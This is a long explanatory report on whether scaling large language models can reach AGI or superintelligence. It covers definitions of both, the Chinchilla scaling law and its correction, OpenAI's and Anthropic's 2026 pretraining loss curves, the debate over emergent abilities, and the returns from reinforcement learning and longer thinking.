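# Can scaling large language models alone reach AGI or superintelligence?

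## What "scaling alone" means and what it would have to achieve

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and developers have made them far more capable over the past several years while using ever more computing power and data. Researchers disagree about whether adding more of both would be enough to produce a machine with the full range of human abilities, or one that far exceeds them. They disagree partly about the evidence, but much of the disagreement comes from people using "scaling" and "general intelligence" to mean different things.

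### How language models learn

An LLM is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network uses these tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all current LLMs use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

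Pretraining sets the values of the parameters. Developers run the network over a very large body of text, compare each prediction with the token that follows, and adjust the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. The pretraining loss is the average error on text held back from training. Because the right answer is always the next token in the text, nobody has to label the data, which let developers train on much of the internet.

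Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and trains the model on its own output. The developer sets a task, such as a mathematics problem, and the model writes many attempts. A program checks them, for example against a known answer or by running a test suite on code, and training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Researchers call such a check a verifiable reward. The model doesn't need human examples of solutions, so it can find methods that its training text lacks. But the feedback is sparse, because an attempt thousands of tokens long may receive only a single mark of right or wrong, whereas pretraining gives a correction at every token. Models trained this way also learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they solve more hard problems when they can write more.

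Scaling can mean pretraining larger networks on more data with more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations. It can also mean doing more reinforcement learning and giving the model the thinking time that this training teaches it to use. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that over the last year the later training stages have begun to overtake pretraining as the heaviest users of compute. The parameters are frozen when training ends, so the model customers use gains no lasting skill from its work.

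Pure scaling means using more compute, data and model size in these training and thinking methods while the methods themselves stay fixed.

### What counts as AGI, and as superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, by one of several definitions, a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it came into use outside the technical literature.

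GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much depends on the choice. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and checks Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. One of these, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

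Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, defines minimal AGI, a comparatively low bar, as an agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he describes a two-stage test. The system first attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and it fails the test if it fails any of them. If it passes, a team with full access to its internals gets a month or two to find an ordinary cognitive task it still cannot do. A near-perfect score on a single benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a system would pass. In the interview, given in December 2025, Legg said that AI systems were weak at learning a job over time, as a new employee does, and at reasoning about pictures, such as judging which of two cars is larger when one is further away. In a text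 that cites results from autumn 2026, Genewein, Legg and colleagues still list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as practical limits of today's models. Astra is therefore probably not AGI by Legg's standard.

Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded DeepMind, uses a more demanding definition of AGI, which requires human-level cognition across the range of human abilities. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he proposed an "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and check whether it derives general relativity. His definition is close to what Legg calls full AGI, which includes exceptional feats such as creating new physical theories and great symphonies. Hassabis expects AGI in this sense within two to three years.

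A third, economic definition is AI that replaces most remote workers, the people who do their whole job through a computer. Astra has not done that, whatever its scores, and no benchmark could show that it had. Forecasts can vary greatly even between milestones that sound similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in one survey, the median dates AI researchers gave for human-level machine performance and for the full automation of labour differed by more than 69 years.

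Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system more capable than large organisations of humans across a very broad range of tasks. Game-playing or protein-folding programs that beat everyone in one domain do not qualify. Legg admits that every definition of ASI he has tried has had some significant problem. Genewein and colleagues nonetheless propose that an ASI should reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and should finish perhaps ten times sooner. They limit the experts to old technology because otherwise the experts could in principle build an ASI and have it do the task.

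### Three readings of "scaling alone"

Under the strictest reading, called pure scaling, methods stay as they are today and only the quantities grow. Even a change to the software around a model counts as a change of method, such as the one that took Astra from 62.7% to 99.9% with no extra training.

A looser reading allows the ordinary improvements laboratories make every year, such as cleaner data, better optimisers, and networks that activate only part of themselves for each token. Forecasters who extrapolate "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, are using this reading whether or not they say so. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times more compute per dollar, spending grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplied together, these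 give 11.25-fold growth a year, which they round down to ten. If methods stay fixed, growth is only 3.75-fold a year. Over five years, the two readings of "scaling" give roughly 180,000-fold and 740-fold growth respectively.

In its broadest sense, "scaling alone" covers any system built on large pretrained networks, including systems with components that nobody has yet made to work. A model that kept lasting memories of its deployment and trained on them would still be an LLM, and its success would count as a success for scaling.

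"Breakthrough" also has several meanings. Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. An evolution adds a component to large pretrained networks, and large research communities are already working on several, such as near-unlimited context, continual learning and reliable decision-making in interactive settings. A shift replaces the architecture, the training objective or the learning procedure, and they consider shifts nearly impossible to predict. They also describe smaller, incremental changes, which they say have together produced most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency. The frozen reading of scaling permits none of these changes. The ordinary-progress reading permits incremental changes, and the broadest reading also permits evolutions, so only the need for a paradigm shift would refute scaling under every reading.

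They describe the current recipe in full, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, frozen parameters, longer thinking, retrieval and tool use, and then write that there is "relatively broad consensus that this is insufficient to reach human-level AGI". They add that the recipe will have to evolve in some ways. They cite no poll for the consensus, and Brockman's remark about Astra shows that not everyone at the top of the industry shares it. Still, the statement carries some weight because it comes from a laboratory with strong commercial reasons to believe in its own recipe. They also allow that the paradigm may evolve fairly smoothly to AGI and beyond, mostly by adding parts.

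Legg's own answer fits this pattern. Asked whether bigger models or more data would make AI reliable, he said that some gaps need particular kinds of data and others need new algorithms. For continual learning, he suggested storing recent experience in something like episodic memory, then using a further process to train it back into the model. He sees no fundamental blocker. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told AFP in early 2025 that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune (2025) reported. Both men reject pure scaling, but Legg expects that the missing pieces can be added to today's networks, while LeCun thinks a different kind of architecture has to replace them.

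What counts as "scaling alone" also changes over time. Large-scale reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning became a standard part of training only after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. A definition limited to the methods in use at the start of that year would exclude this second regime.

### Where the dispute comes from

In the short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision over seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of the domain into a program, which helped for a while. Then progress levelled off, and a more general method that could use far more computation overtook it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, relied on massive search, to the dismay of most computer-chess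 researchers, who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

Sutton's essay, which supporters of scaling often cite, supports their case less than they tend to assume. The methods in its examples changed repeatedly; speech recognition, for instance, went from hand-built rules to statistical models to deep learning. Each time, the winning approach combined a new general method with the compute to run it. Sutton also ends by asking for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", whereas a network trained to predict human writing contains a great deal of what people have discovered. Genewein and colleagues point out that giving brute-force search more compute fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, and that the real gains have come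 from making the search more efficient.

The claim about LLMs in particular, the scaling hypothesis, is that a simple architecture and a simple objective will yield general intelligence at sufficient scale. It took shape around 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3, about a hundred times larger than its predecessor, could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without task-specific training. Brodsky gives the popular version in *Beyond big models*: "the bigger the model, the smarter the AI." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had been objecting to this line of thought since at least 2018. He argued that deep networks generalise badly outside their training data and need explicit symbolic reasoning alongside them. He later argued that scaling laws are observed regularities that could stop holding, and that they measure prediction rather than understanding.

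The most quoted evidence of what researchers think is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The survey was published in March 2025 in a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers (AAAI, 2025).

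The 76% figure may describe considerably fewer people than the survey's 475 respondents, and perhaps those with the strongest views, because people could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. About 20% of all respondents were students, while 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also broader than LLMs, and it leaves open whether yearly improvements count as scaling.

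The survey is also dated, because its respondents answered when reasoning models were at most a few months old. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI systems helped to produce in ten days of November 2026, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, and proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes. Few of the respondents can have expected this so soon. Of those who answered the survey's question on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires, an estimate that now looks much too high. The 76% figure is harder to judge, because mathematics is the domain where programs can check answers most easily, so success there does not establish generality. Laboratories also changed their methods as well as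 their scale between the survey and the proofs.

### The argument for scaling as a chain

Put in full, the case that scaling leads to AGI and on to ASI has five links, and each can fail separately.

1. The curves continue. Loss keeps falling as pretraining grows, and reward keeps rising with more reinforcement learning and longer thinking.
2. The inputs can be supplied. Chips, electricity, data and money keep growing for as long as the curves need them.
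3. Lower loss and higher reward become general ability. Models get better at what people can do across the board, including work that no program can check.
4. General ability replaces labour and raises productivity. Employers can hand over whole jobs, and the economy produces more as a result.
5. Human level leads on to ASI, through further scaling, through very large numbers of cooperating copies, or through AI that improves AI.

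How many of the links must hold depends on the definition. Minimal AGI needs the first three. The remote-worker definition also needs at least the part of the fourth about replacing labour, and ASI needs the fifth. The links also depend on one another. Revenue from AI that does useful work helps pay for the next round of chips and power stations, so a failure in the fourth link would in time weaken the second. On the fifth link, Genewein and colleagues think millions or billions of fast human-level systems would be hard to distinguish from ASI, and suspect the deciding question is whether scaling can be sustained long enough to run them.

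## Pretraining: how prediction error falls with compute, and what that buys

The argument for scaling starts with the claim that loss, a measure of prediction error, keeps falling as pretraining grows. Researchers have measured this over a very wide range of model sizes and can describe it with a short formula, in which returns are steady but shrinking. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show that loss is still falling in their newest models. It is much harder to work out what a lower loss adds to a model's abilities.

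### What the loss measures

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate pretraining loss using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss is the average, over every token in the held-out text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Researchers also call this loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and one that gave 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

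Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. It is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second, so one can read it as the number of equally likely options left at each step.

Loss also depends on the test text and on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Code is usually easier to predict than prose, and a tokenizer that produces longer tokens makes each one harder to predict. Comparing two companies' loss figures therefore doesn't show which has the better model.

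### The scaling law

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they fitted the results with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable. For example, many continuations are possible after "her name was". A/N^α is the loss added because a finite network cannot represent every pattern in the text, and B/D^β is the loss added because the network cannot learn every pattern from finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

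Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the compute C is roughly 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger network leaves fewer tokens to train it on. To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, the two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio, and N^α grows in proportion to D^β. N times D must also grow in proportion to C. Together, these conditions mean that the best network size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of data as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either result back into its penalty term gives the same exponent:

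L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The left-hand side is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give an exponent of 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, a cut of about 30%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154) times the compute, or about 90 times as much. Halving it again takes another 90-fold increase, for a total of more than 8,000 times the original compute.

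The total loss changes even less. The DeepMind team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7), the formula gives a penalty of 0.08 for its size and 0.16 for its data, and a total loss of about 1.94. Ten times the compute would lower that total by only 0.07, or less than 4%.

These small returns add up when compute grows quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that physical compute grows 3.75-fold a year. If the exponent holds, that growth would cut the reducible loss by about 18% a year and leave 36% of it after five years. Including their estimate of algorithmic progress would leave about 16%.

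### How the law changed between 2020 and 2024

In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell as a power law in network size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the network's depth and width mattered little. Laboratories could therefore estimate a training run's loss beforehand, which gave them a reason to spend large sums on a single run.

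The 2020 paper also recommended putting most additional compute into a larger network. With ten times the compute, the network should grow more than fivefold and the data less than twofold. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that network size and training data should grow at about the same rate, which at their scale meant roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter of the data. Both took about the same compute, and Chinchilla did better on most tasks. In their view, the earlier advice arose largely because the 2020 team had not matched its learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. The schedule sets how far each training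 step moves the parameters. Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher was algorithmic progress, since it came from using the same compute better.

The 2022 fit also contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a plot in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula. The published constants fit the reconstructed data poorly and disagreed with the results of two other methods in the DeepMind paper. The reported error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have required several hundred thousand training runs. A member of the DeepMind team later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early.

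The new fit gave α = 0.35, β = 0.37 and E = 1.82. With these values, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%, and halving that loss takes about 50 times as much. The estimate for halving the loss is therefore 90 or 50 times the compute, depending on how the same experiments are fitted, and both estimates are based on models far smaller than today's.

Developers often depart from the compute-optimal split because a smaller model costs less to serve to customers. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Following the formula also requires enough new text. Under the corrected fit, a training run with ten times the compute needs about three times as much text.

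### OpenAI's loss series

For several years, outsiders could hardly check whether frontier models still followed such a curve, because laboratories kept their loss figures secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He proposes perplexity as a common measure that companies could use to compare progress and set shared safety standards.

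The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each one before reinforcement learning, on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives losses of 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1, 0.902 for o3, and 0.876 for GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025. The GPT-4.5 result suggests that bigger runs could have lowered the loss even during this flat period.

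The fall began with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 in November 2026, and a model that OpenAI had not released reached 0.732. The perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from 2.47 with GPT-4o to 2.14 with Astra and 2.08 with the unreleased model. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 40% to 48%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the series for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They fitted two straight lines with a break in February 2026, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times faster. Other reasonable fits give ratios from four to ten, a wide range, as expected with 13 models and only nine months of data after the break.

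In late 2024, many people in the industry believed that pretraining had hit a wall. OpenAI's figures show that its loss had indeed stopped improving much, but it has fallen since, so that level was not a limit. The chart doesn't yet confirm the scaling law, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs, which alone would count as pure scaling, and how much came from using the same compute better.

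### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

One explanation is that OpenAI caught up after a long delay. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described a model that OpenAI finished around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, and gw estimates a gap of about five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. That would have been enough time to fix the problems with pretraining, apply the accumulated research and then do a few larger training runs, some of which may have overlapped. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

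This account combines postponed scale-ups with better methods. Other evidence points to better methods too. Anthropic, for instance, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Raschka expects some gains to come from fairly dull work, such as deciding how much code to put in the training data.

AI systems may also have sped up the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in its training compute, and that METR's best guess was that AI caused most of the speed-up. But that finding comes from another company and concerns scores on an index of benchmarks, not loss. OpenAI's scores on such an index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, according to *nostalgebraist's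 Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread still being updated in late 2026. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's speed-up came instead from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which would have arrived there a year later than at OpenAI.

This explanation of OpenAI's loss also has a timing problem. If Spud was ready in March 2026 after several months of training, OpenAI must have settled most of the model's design in 2025, when AI agents were weaker. AI assistance therefore explains the later part of the fall better than its start.

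Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI concedes that it held out only a small amount of data. OpenAI also may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer produced longer tokens, it could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though it could not have caused the fall that began almost two years later.

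The choice of test data could distort the recent part of the curve more. Because the held-out text comes from a codebase, a larger share of code in training would lower this loss faster than the loss on other text. The models would be better at predicting code, but the chart would overstate their general improvement.

The catch-up account seems the most convincing, because it explains both the flat stretch and the steep one. If it is right, the last nine months are a poor guide to the future. The fall averages about 0.057 a year over the whole period from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra, much slower than METR's recent rate of 0.156.

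### What Anthropic's curve adds

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December 2026 with his own company's series. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he opposes using it alone as a limit on AI development. 机器之心 took the values below from his charts.

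| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
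| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's lower numbers therefore do not mean that its models predict better.

METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR added this comparison to its analysis after Kaplan's article appeared.

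Part of the bend also depends on the unreleased models. The loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then at a rate of 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. Fable 5.2, the released model with the lowest loss, is only about halfway between those last two. This comparison probably exaggerates the acceleration, since Anthropic's chart includes internal models before their release for recent months but not for earlier years.

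Anthropic's researchers also use AI heavily. If AI assistance were the main reason for the break in OpenAI's curve, Anthropic's curve would probably show a similar break. Anthropic's curve is milder, which makes it more likely that much of OpenAI's sudden fall was delayed.

### Why a smooth curve does not predict abilities

Companies can predict loss well enough to plan around it. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that it had accurately forecast the model's final loss from runs with up to 10,000 times less compute. It also forecast the pass rate on some programming problems, but said other abilities remained hard to predict.

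A model can get much better at a difficult task while its loss barely falls, because loss is an average over all tokens and most of them have little to do with difficult abilities. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the result of a hard step of reasoning, and that training raises its probability from 1% to 90%. The model now usually gets this step right, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.000045, which is too small to notice next to the drop of 0.143 between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra.

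A smooth loss curve can consist entirely of sudden changes. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues suggest that networks learn many separate skills, roughly in order of how often each one helps to predict text. If those frequencies follow a power law, the small drops in loss from each skill add up to a smooth power law. The curve then shows how quickly the model gains skills overall, but not which skill comes next. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

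Researchers still dispute how sudden these changes are. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They listed dozens of tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which models scored near chance until a certain scale and then improved quickly. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the improvement.

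Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. If a question has a ten-token answer and earns a mark only when every token is correct, a model that gets each token right half the time answers 0.1% of such questions correctly. At 70% per token it answers 3%, at 90% it answers 35%, and at 95% it answers 60%. The accuracy per token rises steadily, but the score stays near zero and then climbs sharply. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the jumps became gradual.

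This explains many of the jumps but doesn't make abilities easy to forecast. People who use a model for arithmetic need whole answers to be correct, so the sudden rise matters in practice even if the process behind it is smooth. Some jumps also remained under gradual scoring in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024), which compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss did about equally well, and on several tasks they stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold. Loss therefore predicted ability better than size did, but researchers could find the thresholds only by training models past them.

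The comparison also works only for models that were trained similarly after pretraining. OpenAI's o3, for example, scores far higher than GPT-4o on a broad capability index, though their losses are almost the same. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

### The unknown floor

Researchers cannot observe E, the loss that no amount of scaling would remove. They estimate it by extending a fitted curve far beyond the data. The two fits to the Chinchilla experiments give 1.69 and 1.82, a gap about half the size of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

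Uncertainty about the floor makes it hard to judge how much OpenAI achieved in 2026. On its test data, the floor must be below 0.732, because a model has already reached that loss. The fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra removed 47% of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.6, but only 24% if it is 0.3. With the published Chinchilla exponent, a 47% reduction would take about 63 times the effective compute, and a 24% reduction about six times. That exponent may not apply to OpenAI's code, but the example shows why we can't tell from the losses alone whether larger runs were enough to produce the fall.

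The floor doesn't mark the limit of useful ability either. Some of the remaining loss comes from arbitrary facts, such as which name an author chose, and removing it would teach a model little. Reducing other parts may require deep understanding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that ends just before the detective names the culprit. To predict the name reliably, a model has to work out the solution from the clues. If enough of the remaining loss is like this, even a small further fall could bring valuable abilities.

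No point on the loss curve corresponds to human-level general ability. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) tested people on predicting the next token in ordinary text and found them worse than even fairly small models of the time. Yet those models were far less capable than people at most other tasks. A forecast that AGI will arrive at a certain loss therefore needs further evidence linking that loss to AGI.

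### Why capability indices did not break their trend

If lower loss brings more ability, the faster fall in loss since February 2026 should have shown up in tests, but it did not clearly do so. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks, shows no break in trend at that time, and neither does METR's own index, the MCI.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict a single token and in how effectively they use many output tokens to work through a problem, and improving either ability can raise benchmark scores. Both indices let models write as much as they need, and the balance between these two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews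 less thoroughly than its reports.

On this view, OpenAI's scores kept rising during the flat stretch because its models learned to make better use of long reasoning. After February 2026, more of the gain would have come from better prediction and less from better use of output tokens, so the index could continue on much the same trend. Researchers can test this hypothesis by checking whether the faster fall in loss shows up more clearly on tasks where a model must answer without writing out its reasoning, as it should if the hypothesis is right.

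Two findings fit this view, though neither proves it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledges that OpenAI found its models could complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss fell. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated on several measures around the time that reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, where progress followed a single straight line. That would be expected if the acceleration elsewhere came from longer work on each problem, but Epoch AI suggests another possible reason, which is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

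## Reinforcement learning and longer thinking: the second scaling regime

GPT-4o and o3 had almost equal pretraining losses, so the gap in ability between them probably came mostly from the second scaling regime, reinforcement learning combined with longer thinking. Its returns follow different curves from those of pretraining, and researchers disagree about how far developers can scale it.

### One training step

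*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical training step. The software draws 48 mathematics problems, and the model makes 16 separate attempts at each, 768 in total. Each attempt can run to 12,288 tokens of thinking and 2,048 tokens of solution. The attempts differ because the software samples each token at random. A program then compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

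The next step is to calculate how strongly each attempt should change the model. This value, called the attempt's advantage, is its reward minus the average reward of all 16 attempts at the same problem. If four attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one has −0.25. Training raises the probability of every token in the passing attempts and lowers it in the failing ones, in proportion to the advantage. A cap limits the influence of tokens whose probability has changed a lot since the model wrote them. The updated model then writes the next set of attempts.

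If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time.

The method also assigns credit crudely. When an attempt passes, training makes every step in it more likely, including any wrong turns. These errors in credit tend to average out over many attempts, because wrong turns are more common in attempts that fail.

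### Spending compute at run time

After training, users can still get better answers by using more compute. The simplest way is to let the model think for longer, so that it can check what it has written and try another approach.

A model can also make several independent attempts at a problem. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, it has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, since 1 − 0.95^16 = 0.56. Something then has to pick out the right answer. For code, a test suite can do this. Majority voting takes the most common answer, which fails if a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one. Best-of-N sampling takes the answer that a separate program scores highest. Search explores partial solutions as a tree and spends most of the compute on promising branches, as chess programs do.

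Developers can increase training compute and thinking compute separately, either by training a model further without letting it write more or by giving an existing model a larger token budget. They pay for training once, however many people use the model, but thinking adds a cost with every use. The two still affect each other, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought.

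### Ord's estimate of the returns

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by making longer thinking worthwhile, and that scaling up the training itself brings poor returns.

For the first claim, Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model it probably derives from. When both use about the same number of tokens, the reasoning model does only slightly better on a mathematics benchmark. Most of its lead comes from using about 30 times as many tokens.

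The second claim rests mainly on charts OpenAI published when it launched o1 and o3. The charts plot scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, against the logarithm of compute.

| What OpenAI increased | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1's thinking | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1's reinforcement learning | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
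| Reinforcement learning from early o1 to o3 | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Ord concludes that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more thinking. The charts broadly support this. At the rates in the last two rows, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 or 7,400 times the training compute.

Ord also compares successive models. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needs about a third as many tokens for the same score. The comparison is fairly clean because the two models' pretraining losses barely differ. Ord finds a similar threefold reduction in tokens between o3 and GPT-5, but OpenAI hasn't published how much more reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, so this fits the rule only if the increase was again about tenfold.

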